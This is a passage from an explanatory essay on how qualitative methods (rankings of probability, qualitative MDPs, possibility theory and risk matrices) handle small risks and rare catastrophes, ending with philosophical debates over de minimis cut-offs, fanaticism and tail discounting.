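The total expected loss is 1.5, so the operator should inspect. In the calculus, the three accidents combined still have the value (−, 1), so running the plant ranks higher. A big-stepped distribution makes the probabilities fall quickly, but here the losses rise just as quickly, so the expected losses add up. The error is small with three accidents and grows with each further one of this kind. This matters for catastrophes because the rarest accidents are often the most destructive.

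### How often real risks qualify

The condition is very demanding. Each world must be more probable than all the less likely worlds combined, so as worlds are added from the least likely up, their total probability at least doubles each time. With 30 worlds, the least likely must have a probability below 1 in 500 million. With one world for a normal day and 1,000 for different accidents, that probability must be below 1 in 10^301.

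Two identical valves are enough to break the condition, because the world where only the left valve sticks is as likely as the world where only the right one does. If the daily risk doesn't change and the plant can explode only once, an explosion on Monday and an explosion on Tuesday are also almost equally likely. The difference is about 1 in 10,000, which is far too small to meet the condition. Real risks probably meet it only when there are a few possible failures of very different kinds, as in the plant with one valve.

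Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not work for lotteries, because it needs some worlds to be much more probable than others in any context. This requirement is more reasonable for their purpose, reasoning about what is normally true, than for safety engineering. *A big-stepped probability approach for discovering default rules* uses the same distributions to extract general rules from a database of examples. A rule about what generally happens can be useful despite many kinds of exception, but a safety engineer needs to know the total probability of those exceptions.

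The operator can restore the condition by grouping all 1,000 hazards into a single world called "explosion", with a probability of 9.5%. There are then only two worlds, and the more likely one outweighs the other. The explosion now has rank 0, so running the plant is worth (−, −1) and the operator inspects. But the operator has to combine the probabilities before converting them to ranks to get the 9.5%.

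### Planning over many steps

Planning makes small risks especially hard to avoid, since a plan may expose someone to the same danger at every step. Computer scientists often describe such problems as Markov decision processes. A system is in one of several states, and the agent chooses an act u in each state i. The act has an immediate cost g(i, u) and leads to each state j with some probability p(j). A discount factor α, slightly below 1, gives less weight to later costs. If J(i) is the lowest expected total cost from state i onwards, then

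J(i) = the minimum, over acts u, of [g(i, u) + α × the sum, over states j, of p(j) × J(j)].

This is the Bellman equation. A program can solve it by value iteration, which starts with a guess for J, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until the values converge.

Blai Bonet and Judea Pearl consider what happens when the agent knows only orders of magnitude, in *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs*, a paper from 2002. Let g°, p° and J° be the exponents of ε for the costs and probabilities, so that a higher exponent means a smaller quantity. The equation becomes

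J°(i) = the maximum, over acts u, of min[g°(i, u), the minimum, over states j, of (p°(j) + J°(j))].

(The paper swaps the maximum and minimum, which contradicts its definition of an order as the lowest exponent.) The discount factor disappears because multiplying by a constant doesn't change an order of magnitude.

Bonet and Pearl observe that the equation's solution usually has the same value in every state except the goal. Suppose the operator has to deliver a batch of paint, and each day of work costs 1. The remaining cost is 1 when delivery is one day away and, if α is close to 1, almost 50 when it is fifty days away. Both costs have order 0, so comparing orders gives the operator no reason to prefer a one-day plan to a fifty-day plan. The values can differ if some states lead to a loss of a higher order that the operator could avoid from other states, but the equation does not distinguish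 between costs of the same order.

The equation also doesn't reflect how long a danger lasts. Suppose an explosion has rank 2 on each day and would cost 1,000,000. The daily expected loss then has order 2 − 3 = −1, and by the equation so does the expected loss over 1,000 days. An operator who relied on these orders wouldn't care whether a repair crew came tomorrow or in 1,000 days, although each day of delay can add as much as 100 to the expected loss.

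### Value iteration with polynomials

Bonet and Pearl fix this by restoring enough numerical information for the sums to grow. For each act, the program converts the ranks of the next states into polynomials in ε, using the formula that gives worlds of equal rank equal probability. It then runs ordinary value iteration, but adds and multiplies polynomials, or more generally series in powers of ε, instead of numbers. It compares two costs by their coefficients at the lowest power of ε where they differ.

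They prove that when α is below 1 and there are finitely many states and acts, this equation has exactly one solution and value iteration converges to it. The solution also gives the best stationary plan (one that always prescribes the same act in the same state). A cost of 50 is now greater than a cost of 1, so the operator delivers the paint by the shorter route. Likewise, 1,000ε² is greater than ε², so if two plans have the same costs, the operator prefers the one with fewer days of danger.

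The program treats a term with a higher power of ε as smaller, however large its coefficient. It counts 1,000ε² as less than ε, because that is true once ε is small enough. But at ε = 0.01, 1,000ε² is 0.1, ten times ε.

Suppose the plant has a rank-2 chance of exploding each day, an explosion costs 1/ε and ends production, and α is 0.999. If V is the expected discounted loss from running the plant indefinitely, then

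V = ε² × 1/ε + α × (1 − ε²) × V,

which gives V = ε / (0.001 + 0.999ε²). The leading term is 1,000ε. A permanent repair costs 1, and the program counts 1 as greater than 1,000ε, so the operator never buys the repair. At ε = 0.01, V is about 9.1, and the repair would be cheap at several times the price.

The program has the information it needs to avoid this mistake. If the operator put ε = 0.01 into the formula for V before comparing the costs, the repair would be the better choice. But this requires a definite value for ε, and Bonet and Pearl designed the method for cases where people have only rough estimates.

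The method also treats dangers that arrive together differently from dangers that arrive one after another. If 1,000 mutually exclusive accidents all have rank 2 on the same day, the method divides a total probability of about ε² among them, giving each about ε²/1,000. If a single accident of rank 2 is possible on each of 1,000 days, the probabilities add up to about 1,000ε². If each accident is equally likely, the total risk should be about the same in both cases, but the method makes it a thousand times larger when the accidents are spread over time.

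### Dangers the operator can't see

The problem gets worse when the agent can't observe the state directly. An ordinary planning program then keeps a probability distribution over the possible states and updates it after every act and observation. There are infinitely many distributions, which prevents Bonet and Pearl from extending their convergence proof, so they replace the distributions with ranking functions. To predict the next state, the agent adds the ranks along each path and takes the minimum.

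Suppose a sound valve sticks with a probability of 1 in 100 each day, which is rank 1 at ε = 0.01, and a stuck valve stays stuck. The operator is certain at the start that the valve is sound, and has no gauge to check it later. After one day, "the valve is stuck" has rank 1. On the second day, the valve could already have been stuck, at rank 1 + 0, or it could stick now, at rank 0 + 1. The rank is the minimum of these, so it is 1 again, and it stays at 1 on every later day. After 1,000 days, the probability that the valve is stuck is more than 99.99%, but the operator still believes it is sound.

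Converting these ranks into polynomials doesn't correct them, because the program converts them after taking the minimum. It gives the stuck valve a probability of ε, or 1 in 100, however long the operator has gone without checking. An operator who relied on the program would have no more reason to check the valve after three years than after one day.

### Planning with possibilities

Possibility theory leads to a similar planning method. Fargier and colleagues study decision trees in which each branch leads to further choices or a final outcome. In the purely ordinal version, a path is as possible as its least possible step, and an outcome is as possible as the most possible path to it. Because this method doesn't multiply possibilities, it can exaggerate the danger of a long chain of failures. But like ranks, it doesn't count repeated opportunities for an accident. For a valve with a daily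 explosion risk of 0.0001, an explosion within 10,000 days still has possibility 0.0001, or rank 2.

These simple operations do make plans easy to compute. The polynomial-time result that Fargier and colleagues prove for order-of-magnitude expected utility also holds for the cautious and hopeful rules, Giang and Shenoy's rule, and likely dominance. Under these rules, improving one part of a plan never makes the whole plan worse, so a program can work backwards from the last choices, keeping the best continuation at each point.

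Another rule combines possibilities with numerical utilities. In its cautious form, the agent adds up the increases in utility, each multiplied by the necessity of reaching at least that level. Improving one part of a plan can then make the whole plan worse, and finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Despite this extra difficulty, the rule still doesn't add up many small dangers. If an explosion has utility 0 and a normal day has utility 1, running the plant with 1,000 hazards is worth 0.9999, the same as with one.

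Bonet and Pearl argue that the earlier possibilistic methods also leave too many plans tied. Lexicographic comparisons can break such ties, but the options here are not tied. A cautious operator facing the 1,000 hazards strictly prefers running the plant (0.9999) to inspecting it (0.99), so the comparison ends before the other 999 hazards can affect it.

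## Tests of ranks against numerical probability

Ranks lose information even before anyone combines them, because turning a probability into a rank involves rounding. The conversion rule given earlier amounts to taking the logarithm of the probability to base ε and rounding down. With ε = 0.1, it gives these results:

| Probability | Logarithm to base 0.1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | 1.004 | 1 |
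| 0.011 | 1.959 | 1 |
| 0.0099 | 2.004 | 2 |

The first two probabilities share a rank despite differing by a factor of nine, and the last two have different ranks even though they are nearly equal. Suppose a precaution costs 30 and would prevent a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 99 at a probability of 0.099, so the precaution is worth buying. At 0.011 the expected loss is 11, so it isn't. Wilson's calculus recommends the precaution in both cases and leaves the choice open at 0.0099.

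Giang and Shenoy describe a shortcut for ε = 0.1 that counts the zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Its result differs from the rank given by the logarithm to base ε only for exact powers of ε. For example, a probability of 0.1 has no such zeros, so counting gives it rank 0, but the logarithm gives it rank 1.

### How the choice of ε can change a decision

In an earlier example, an inspection that cost 50 removed a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 1,000,000, which is an expected loss of 10. The operator should skip the inspection, but Wilson's calculus can recommend skipping it, recommend buying it or leave the choice open, depending on ε.

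| ε | Rank of the explosion | Order of the loss | Order of the inspection's cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 8 | 2 | Skip |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | Undecided |
| 0.01 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Inspect |

Two analysts who agree on every probability and every loss can therefore give opposite advice. Their advice also depends on how they rank exact powers of ε. At ε = 0.1, counting zeros gives the explosion rank 4 instead of 5, which changes the middle verdict to "inspect".

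### Which part of the car to check first

In 1994, two groups of researchers tested how much this rounding matters when diagnosing car faults. Each group took a network of numerical probabilities linking faults to symptoms, converted the probabilities to ranks, and compared the diagnoses from the two versions.

Darwiche and Goldszmidt considered six possible faults in a car whose engine wouldn't start. There were eight combinations of symptoms, depending on whether the gas gauge read empty, whether the lights worked, and whether the engine turned over. For each combination, they ordered the faults once by probability and once by rank.

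At ε = 0.2, the two orders agreed in all eight cases, apart from some ties among the ranks. At ε = 0.02, the ranks put the wrong fault first in three cases. In all three, the gauge read empty and the numerical method made an empty tank the most likely fault, but the ranks favoured a bad fuel pump. In two of these cases, the ranks implied a belief that the pump was bad and the tank wasn't empty. A mechanic who acted on that belief would start work on the pump when the car probably only needed gas.

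The cause was lost information. The network specifies how likely the engine is to start under various conditions. At ε = 0.02, "the engine starts" and "the engine doesn't start" both had rank 0 under four of these conditions, so the ranks didn't distinguish between them. At ε = 0.2, one always had a higher rank than the other.

Darwiche and Goldszmidt suggest that because the orders are so similar, repair recommendations should be similar too. This is reasonable for ε = 0.2 but much less so for ε = 0.02, where the mechanic would start with a different part in three of eight cases. They planned a further study to compare the decisions themselves.

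### Chains and forks

The ranks and probabilities differed more on the strength of the beliefs than on the order of the faults, and Darwiche and Goldszmidt traced this to two patterns of cause and effect. One is a chain, in which each component affects the next. Suppose that each component fails with probability 0.8 if the one before it has failed, and with probability 0.2 if not. If the first has failed, the second has an 80% chance of having failed too, the third 68%, and the eleventh only 50.3%. At ε = 0.2, however, the ranks imply a belief of firmness 1 that each later component has failed. Under the minimum law, the doubts do not accumulate along the chain, just as they did not for the valve that nobody checked for 1,000 days.

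The other pattern is a fork, in which one hidden fault can produce many symptoms. Suppose each symptom appears with probability 0.8 if the fault is present and 0.2 if it isn't, and the fault begins at rank 5. An observer who has seen fewer than five symptoms believes that the next one won't appear. After five, the observer suspends judgement, and after six or more, they believe that the next one will appear. (The paper puts the point of suspension at six symptoms, but its formula gives five.) Both beliefs have firmness 1, however many symptoms the observer has seen.

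If the fault's initial probability is 0.00032 (rank 5 at ε = 0.2), the probability of the next symptom is about 0.25 after four symptoms, 0.35 after five and 0.54 after six. The ranks therefore switch at about the right time. But if the next symptom would be dangerous, an observer who relies on the ranks gets no sign of growing danger until the fifth symptom.

### When the faults are rare

*An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Henrion, Provan and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger test on a similar network. The network covered nine specific car faults, plus three catch-all faults for causes it didn't list. For each of the twelve faults, the researchers listed the most typical findings, such as the state of the lights and the age of the battery. They then removed the findings one at a time, starting with the most expensive to check, but always kept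 the fact that the engine didn't start. This produced 116 test cases.

The numerical method gave each fault a probability, and its score was the probability it gave to the true fault. The ranking method gave a "plausible set" of the faults with the lowest rank. It scored 1/n if the true fault was one of the n faults in this set, and 0 otherwise.

In a preliminary comparison on 72 cases, the ranks scored best at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, so Henrion and colleagues used 0.1 for the rest. With the network's original probabilities, the two methods scored almost the same, rising from about 0.15 with one finding to about 0.47 with ten. The plausible set shrank from seven faults to an average of 1.21. Neither method scored much above 0.5 even with all the findings, because some of the faults were indistinguishable in the network.

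The faults in the original network were very rare, so Henrion and colleagues repeated the test with higher probabilities of a fault before anyone looks at the car (prior probabilities).

| Average prior probability of a fault | Highest prior probability | Ranks compared with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.001 | About as good |
| 0.004 | 0.01 | About as good |
| 0.018 | 0.048 | About as good |
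| 0.034 | 0.091 | About as good |
| 0.089 | 0.231 | Much worse |
| 0.214 | 0.500 | Much worse |

They conclude that ranks become less reliable once the average exceeds about 0.03. But they tested no averages between 0.034 and 0.089, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range. The highest prior probabilities may explain the decline. In the first four rows, every fault has a probability below 0.1, so at ε = 0.1 every fault starts with a rank of at least 1. In the last two rows, some faults start at rank 0, which does not count against them. If so, the limit depends on ε and the probabilities of the most common faults rather than on the average.

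Ranks did as well as numerical probabilities when all the faults were rare, which supports using ranks in one respect. But the test was fairly easy. Each case contained only the typical signs of one fault, so no finding was misleading. The faults also contributed almost equal numbers of cases, although some were originally a hundred times as common as others. Henrion and colleagues caution that they used a single, simple network.

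### What a diagnosis score leaves out

Neither study assigned losses to the faults, so a method scored just as badly for missing a loose fan belt as for missing a fault that could start a fire.

Suppose the findings leave a dead battery at rank 0 and a leaking fuel line at rank 1. The plausible set then contains only the dead battery. If the battery is dead, the ranking method gets a perfect score, even though it assigns the leak zero probability. At ε = 0.1, rank 1 means a probability of more than 1 in 100. If a fire would cost 10,000 and checking the fuel line costs 10, ignoring the leak means accepting an expected loss of more than 100 to save 10. The scoring method discards every fault above the lowest rank, just as the belief-only rule discards every disbelieved world.

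Henrion and colleagues expected the choice between ranks and numbers to matter less in a test of decisions than it did in their own test. This is reasonable if the worst result of a mistake is an hour spent on the wrong part, but not if one unlikely fault would do far more harm than the others. They left open whether the method could be extended to utilities. Marinescu and Wilson's experiments included payoffs, and the errors were much larger when half of the payoffs were losses.

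### Risk matrices

Most research that pairs ordinal grades with losses concerns a cruder device, the risk matrix. This grid has a row for each category of likelihood, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain", and a column for each category of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Each cell is coloured, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. An organisation places each hazard in a cell and deals with those in red cells first.

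A ranking function has laws for calculating the joint rank of two failures and for updating ranks on new evidence. A risk matrix has neither, and it rates hazards rather than acts, so it doesn't compare the cost of a precaution with its benefit. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, also points out that multiplication isn't defined for ordinal categories, although people routinely number the categories and multiply the numbers.

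Some matrices are closer to ranks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives as examples a likelihood category of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year and a severity category of 1 to 10 deaths or the equivalent in injuries. If every category spans a factor of ten, as these do, a row works like a rank at ε = 0.1 and a column like the order of a loss. Even then, expected losses in the same cell can differ by a factor of almost 100.

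Whoever colours the cells of a risk matrix decides how to trade likelihood against severity. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) argues that the colours are meaningless unless they express the preferences of the person making the decision. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix whose scores are 0.4 times the likelihood category plus 0.6 times the severity category. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8, the same as a marginal loss that is highly likely. The Army gives no reason for the weights. Whether they make sense depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than a marginal loss, which the category names don't specify.

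### How few risks a matrix can compare

In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) measures risk as probability times severity. He finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

A calculation shows why the fraction is so small. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and a matrix divides each scale into three equal parts. The top right cell is red, the five cells in the left column and bottom row are green, and the other three are yellow. The colours guarantee a correct comparison only when one hazard is red and the other is green. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, this happens for 2 × 1/9 × 5/9 of all pairs, or about 12%. The matrix ranks two hazards in the same cell no better than chance.

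Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that this colouring is the only one possible for a three-by-three matrix under three fairly mild conditions. Every red hazard must be a greater risk than every green one. A small increase in probability and severity must not take a hazard straight from green to red. Hazards of equal risk must have the same colour as far as possible. Cox proves that the whole bottom row is green in any matrix that meets these conditions.

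The rarest catastrophes fall in the bottom row. In the three-by-three matrix, a 30% chance of the worst possible loss is green, with a risk of 0.3. A 40% chance of a loss 0.4 times as large is yellow, although its risk is only 0.16. Narrower categories at the bottom of the likelihood scale would confine the problem to smaller probabilities. But the lowest category always extends down to 0, so the matrix would still have a row in which even the worst outcome gets the lowest rating.

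Grouping very different frequencies in the top category of a scale can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from Cox in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both spills arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The first machine is then rated a medium risk, because each spill is negligible, and the second a high risk. Yet the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

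Severity scales have a similar ceiling. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) uses British health service criteria that put both an incident that leads to a death and one that affects a large number of patients in the top category. A disaster in that category could become a thousand times worse and still have the same rating.

### Worse than tossing a coin

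Cox also proves that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour and colleagues set out the argument for a matrix with two categories on each scale. A hazard is a high risk if both its frequency and its severity are high, a low risk if both are low, and a medium risk otherwise. Cox assumes that

frequency = z − severity,

where z is a constant, so that more severe hazards are always less frequent. Suppose z is 0.75 and anything above 0.5 counts as high.

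| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. The hazards with middling frequency and severity are therefore the greatest risks, but they fall in the "low" cell. With these numbers, every low-rated hazard is a greater risk than every medium-rated one. Anyone choosing between a medium and a low hazard would always be wrong if they followed the matrix, but would be right half the time if they chose at random.

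Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, which Vatanpour and colleagues expect to be common because risk managers work hardest to make the most serious hazards rare. In this example, though, the matrix rates the rare disaster too highly rather than neglecting it, because the severity doesn't make up for a frequency as low as 0.05. The opposite error can occur if severity rises faster than frequency falls, because the largest expected losses may then be in the green bottom row. A negative correlation alone doesn't determine which error will occur.

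### A test on blood transfusions

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires.

The matrix nevertheless separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, although the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest. Vatanpour and colleagues found misrankings only after they added four invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these as medium, with risk values of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated a real virus with a value of 3 as low.

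The real hazards were a limited test, because hardly any of them fell outside the low category. The correct order also depends on severity numbers that Vatanpour and colleagues chose themselves. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and the TT virus, which causes minimal harm, a severity of 10. With a frequency of 1 in a million, HIV then has a risk of 0.1, one thirtieth of the TT virus's risk of 3. If HIV's severity were a hundred times higher, HIV would have the greater risk. When the category for the most severe harms is open-ended, much of the quantitative answer depends on the severity number someone chooses.

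### Replies from defenders

Vatanpour and colleagues don't want organisations to abandon risk matrices. They think filling one in can start a useful discussion about what might go wrong, as long as the result informs the decision and doesn't replace it. Julian Talbot (2018) likewise recommends matrices for getting quick results in workshops and for presenting data, though he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. He also objects that critics of the method rely on poor examples, with badly defined consequence categories.

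Well-designed matrices do help, but many organisations may not have them. According to a summary in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the papers in one review contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Vatanpour and colleagues describe one remedy from drinking water safety in Alberta, where analysts give each category a number and rate each risk by the product of frequency and consequence. This probably avoids results worse than chance, but it requires the right numbers, and many people use a matrix because they want to avoid needing them.

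The defence that a risk matrix starts discussion is weakest for rare catastrophes. A workshop can use a matrix to start discussing a hazard in a red cell, but participants usually move on from one rated green. If the lowest-probability row is green, they may never discuss how bad its worst outcome would be.

### A repaired matrix for weather warnings

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) addresses some of these faults with a matrix that weather services can use to turn forecasts into public warnings. In its example, at least a 10% chance of more than 100 mm of rain in Sydney in a day is enough for a yellow warning. Rain above 150 mm counts as severe, and rain above 200 mm as extreme.

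They begin with a flaw in matrices that treat moderate, severe and extreme weather as separate categories. Suppose one forecast gives each of the three a 9% chance, while another gives moderate rain 11% and the others 0%. The first forecast leads to no warning because no category reaches 10%, while the second leads to a yellow warning. Yet the first gives a 27% chance of rain that is moderate or worse, compared with 11% for the second. As with the plant's many hazards, the mistake comes from grading the probabilities before adding them up.

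Taggart and Wilke therefore make the categories overlap, so that "moderate" means moderate or worse and "severe" means severe or worse. The forecaster grades the probability of each, and the public gets the highest resulting warning. The first forecast now also leads to a warning. Taggart and Wilke add a scoring method that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their probabilities as the service directs. They test it on simulated forecasts and illustrate it with a tropical cyclone that struck Queensland in 2023. The method measures how well people forecast, but it doesn't test whether the warnings reduce losses compared with warnings chosen by expected utility.

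Under the repair, the lowest likelihood category still never triggers a warning. Taggart and Wilke require this because every kind of severe weather is always at least slightly possible, so the service would otherwise have to issue warnings every day. Suppose there is a 9% chance of extreme rain and otherwise no chance of even moderate rain. All three overlapping categories have a probability of 9%, so the service issues no warning, although it would issue one for an 11% chance of moderate rain. The service could add a category for probabilities between 1% and 10% and give a warning there only for extreme rain. It would still have to choose a probability below which it issues no warning, however destructive the rain might be.

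## Whether small probabilities may be ignored

An operator who refuses to pay 1 to remove an expected loss of 100 is making a mistake only if expected utility is the right standard. Some philosophers think it isn't, and that a rational person may ignore a risk if its probability is small enough. Risk managers call such a risk *de minimis*, after the maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes a cook who is missing an ingredient and wonders whether to drive to the shops. The cook considers the time and effort but not the chance of killing someone on the way, knowing that this could happen but not thinking it worth considering.

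### The case for a cut-off

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Later in the century, the naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, which he took to be roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within the next day. Men of that age don't worry about dying by tomorrow, so Buffon thought nobody need worry about anything less likely. The explosion in the plant example has a probability of exactly 1 in 10,000.

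Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that rationality doesn't require anyone to take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. His main evidence is a gamble called the Pasadena game. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n/n if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. The outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected utility. The sum of this infinite series depends on the order of the terms, so the game has no definite expected utility. With Buffon's cut-off, only the first thirteen tosses count, because the probability that the first head comes on the fourteenth is 1 in 16,384, which is below the cut-off. The game is then worth about 0.73, whatever the order.

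Bradley Monton's 2019 defence of a cut-off relies on cases closer to rare catastrophes. In Martin Smith's version, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but you can't rule it out, and a one-in-a-billion chance of several billion deaths is an expected loss of several lives. Under expected utility theory, you should therefore hand over the wallet. Even if you lower the probability to one in a hundred billion, the expected loss could still be large enough to require this, because the war might also prevent countless future people from being born. Monton thinks you should ignore the threat, while Martin Smith claims only that you may.

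A cut-off would also help people who believe that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. If every headache is equally bad, this view fits expected utility only if death is infinitely bad. But an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so these people could never justify driving to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend. With a cut-off, they can ignore the small chance of a fatal accident.

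### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the pattern in these examples fanaticism. *Expected Value Fanaticism* illustrates it with two charities. One saves a life for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The second has higher expected utility because it saves 10 lives on average. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people has the same expected utility as the second, and the probability can keep falling as long as the number of lives rises to match.

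A theory is fanatical if, for any sure good and any positive probability p, some larger good with probability p is better. Expected utility theory is fanatical if utility has no upper limit, because a chance p of a prize more than 1/p times as good as the sure one has higher expected utility. For losses, fanaticism means that any precaution, however expensive, is worth taking against a disaster of any positive probability if the disaster is bad enough. By this reasoning, an operator should pay 1,000,000 to prevent a disaster with a probability of 1 in 10^21 if the loss would exceed 10^27.

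Order-of-magnitude expected utility is fanatical in the same way, since a disaster of any finite rank counts if the loss is large enough. Giang and Shenoy's rule avoids this by assuming there is a worst outcome. The belief-only rule and likely dominance also avoid it, but only by neglecting disbelieved disasters, however large.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

It is hard to avoid fanaticism without accepting something just as strange. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers its probability. The person accepts 50,000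 swaps, ends up with a ticket that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of the value of gambles must have at least one of these properties:

1. Recklessness: for any finite payoff and any positive probability, there is some finite payoff that is better to have with that probability than the first payoff is to have for certain. This is almost the same as fanaticism.
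2. Timidity: however strictly one defines a slight drop in probability, there is some payoff for which no finite increase in its size can make up for such a drop.
3. Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, we can construct a chain of gambles, each better than the last, in which the probability falls by slight steps from certainty to any positive number. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

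The same reasoning applies to losses. A 99.9% chance of losing 10 seems worse than losing 1 for certain, and a 99.8% chance of losing 100 seems worse still. If every such step makes things worse, then a tiny chance of some enormous loss is worse than the initial sure loss, however large that sure loss is.

A cut-off breaks the chain by being timid, which means that it lets a tiny drop in probability outweigh any increase in the stakes. Buffon's cut-off ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000. An operator who uses it will pay for an inspection to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000, but will pay nothing to remove a 1 in 10,001 chance of losing a trillion.

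Expected utility can also break the chain if there is a limit to how bad a loss can be. Beckstead and Thomas doubt there is one, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. A limit would also encourage gambling with catastrophes. Near the limit, doubling a loss adds almost nothing to its badness, so a small chance of avoiding the loss could justify a large chance of doubling it.

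They also argue that timidity conflicts with comparisons that look obvious. Suppose a timid theory holds that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. The 10% can be divided into a main part of 9.9% and a remainder of 0.1%. Multiplying the lives saved in the main part by ten, while saving one life fewer in the remainder, seems a clear improvement. After 1,000 such changes, the remainder saves nobody, and the gamble has become a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. If every change was an improvement, this gamble must be better than the original, which the theory denied.

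Timid theories can also make an act's value depend on distant events. If value has an upper limit and wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might now have only trivial value.

One objection to recklessness is that, as Beckstead and Thomas show, a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite one. Another is that if people who are unsure which theory of value is right weigh the theories by expected utility, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes them reckless too. The stranger with the nuclear threat is therefore a real problem for expected utility, but ignoring probabilities below a cut-off replaces that problem with another one.

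### Dividing a risk into parts

A cut-off has another problem that expected utility doesn't share. Suppose an explosion has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and would cost 1,000,000, while an inspection costs 1. Ten valves are equally likely to cause the explosion, and at most one of them will fail. The operator ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000.

| How the operator lists the outcomes | Probability of each | Expected loss that counts | Choice |
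|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome: "explosion" | 1 in 2,000 | 500 | Inspect |
| Ten outcomes, one for each valve | 1 in 20,000 | 0 | Run |

The danger is the same in both rows. Martin Smith gives a similar example about drilling into a wall that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, with blue and brown asbestos equally likely. Suppose the owner may ignore any risk below 1 in 15,000. The owner cannot ignore the risk of asbestos as a whole, but can ignore it after dividing it by colour, because each colour has only a 1 in 20,000 chance.

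If outcomes are listed as finely as possible, a rule that ignores small probabilities can ignore even a certain catastrophe. Suppose a plant is certain to explode tomorrow and is equally likely to do so at any second of the day. Each second then has a probability of 1 in 86,400. An operator who considers the seconds separately can ignore them all, because each falls below the cut-off. This leaves no outcomes of running the plant from which to calculate an expected utility.

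One repair is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome. But when the outcomes are divided very finely, they may all be about equally likely, so the operator ignores none of them.

In *Against the de minimis principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) conclude that a theory of how people should decide should not include a cut-off. They argue that either following it will mean ignoring things nobody should ignore, such as a person's certain death, or ordinary people with limited information and reasoning ability will be unable to use it. The operator can avoid the mistake in the table by adding up all the ways the plant could explode before applying the cut-off. For a plant with thousands of parts, that is most of the work of calculating the expected utility.

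Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the lower tail if the probability of getting it *or anything worse* is below the cut-off, and in the upper tail if the probability of getting it or anything better is below the cut-off. The agent compares acts by their expected value outside the tails and uses the tails only to break ties. In the plant with ten valves, "an explosion or worse" has a probability of 1 in 2,000 however finely the operator lists the outcomes, so the explosion counts. Taggart and Wilke made the same repair to weather warnings. Under tail discounting, a danger whose total probability is below the cut-off can still only break ties, however large the loss.

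### The same choice many times

In 2016, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued against Nicholas Smith that an agent who ignores a small risk every time it comes up may be almost certain to suffer a disaster eventually.

Suppose the explosion has a probability of 1 in 20,000, again just below the operator's cut-off, and costs 1,000,000. A company faces the choice 100,000 times, at plants that fail independently. If it always pays 1 for an inspection, it spends 100,000. If it never does, it has a 99.3% chance of at least one explosion and should expect about five. Ignoring the risk is therefore almost certain to cost more than removing it.

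Smith could reply that his principle doesn't fix one cut-off for every decision, so the company could treat the 100,000 choices as a single large gamble and apply a cut-off to that. But then whether an operator should inspect a plant today would depend on how many similar choices other operators will make.

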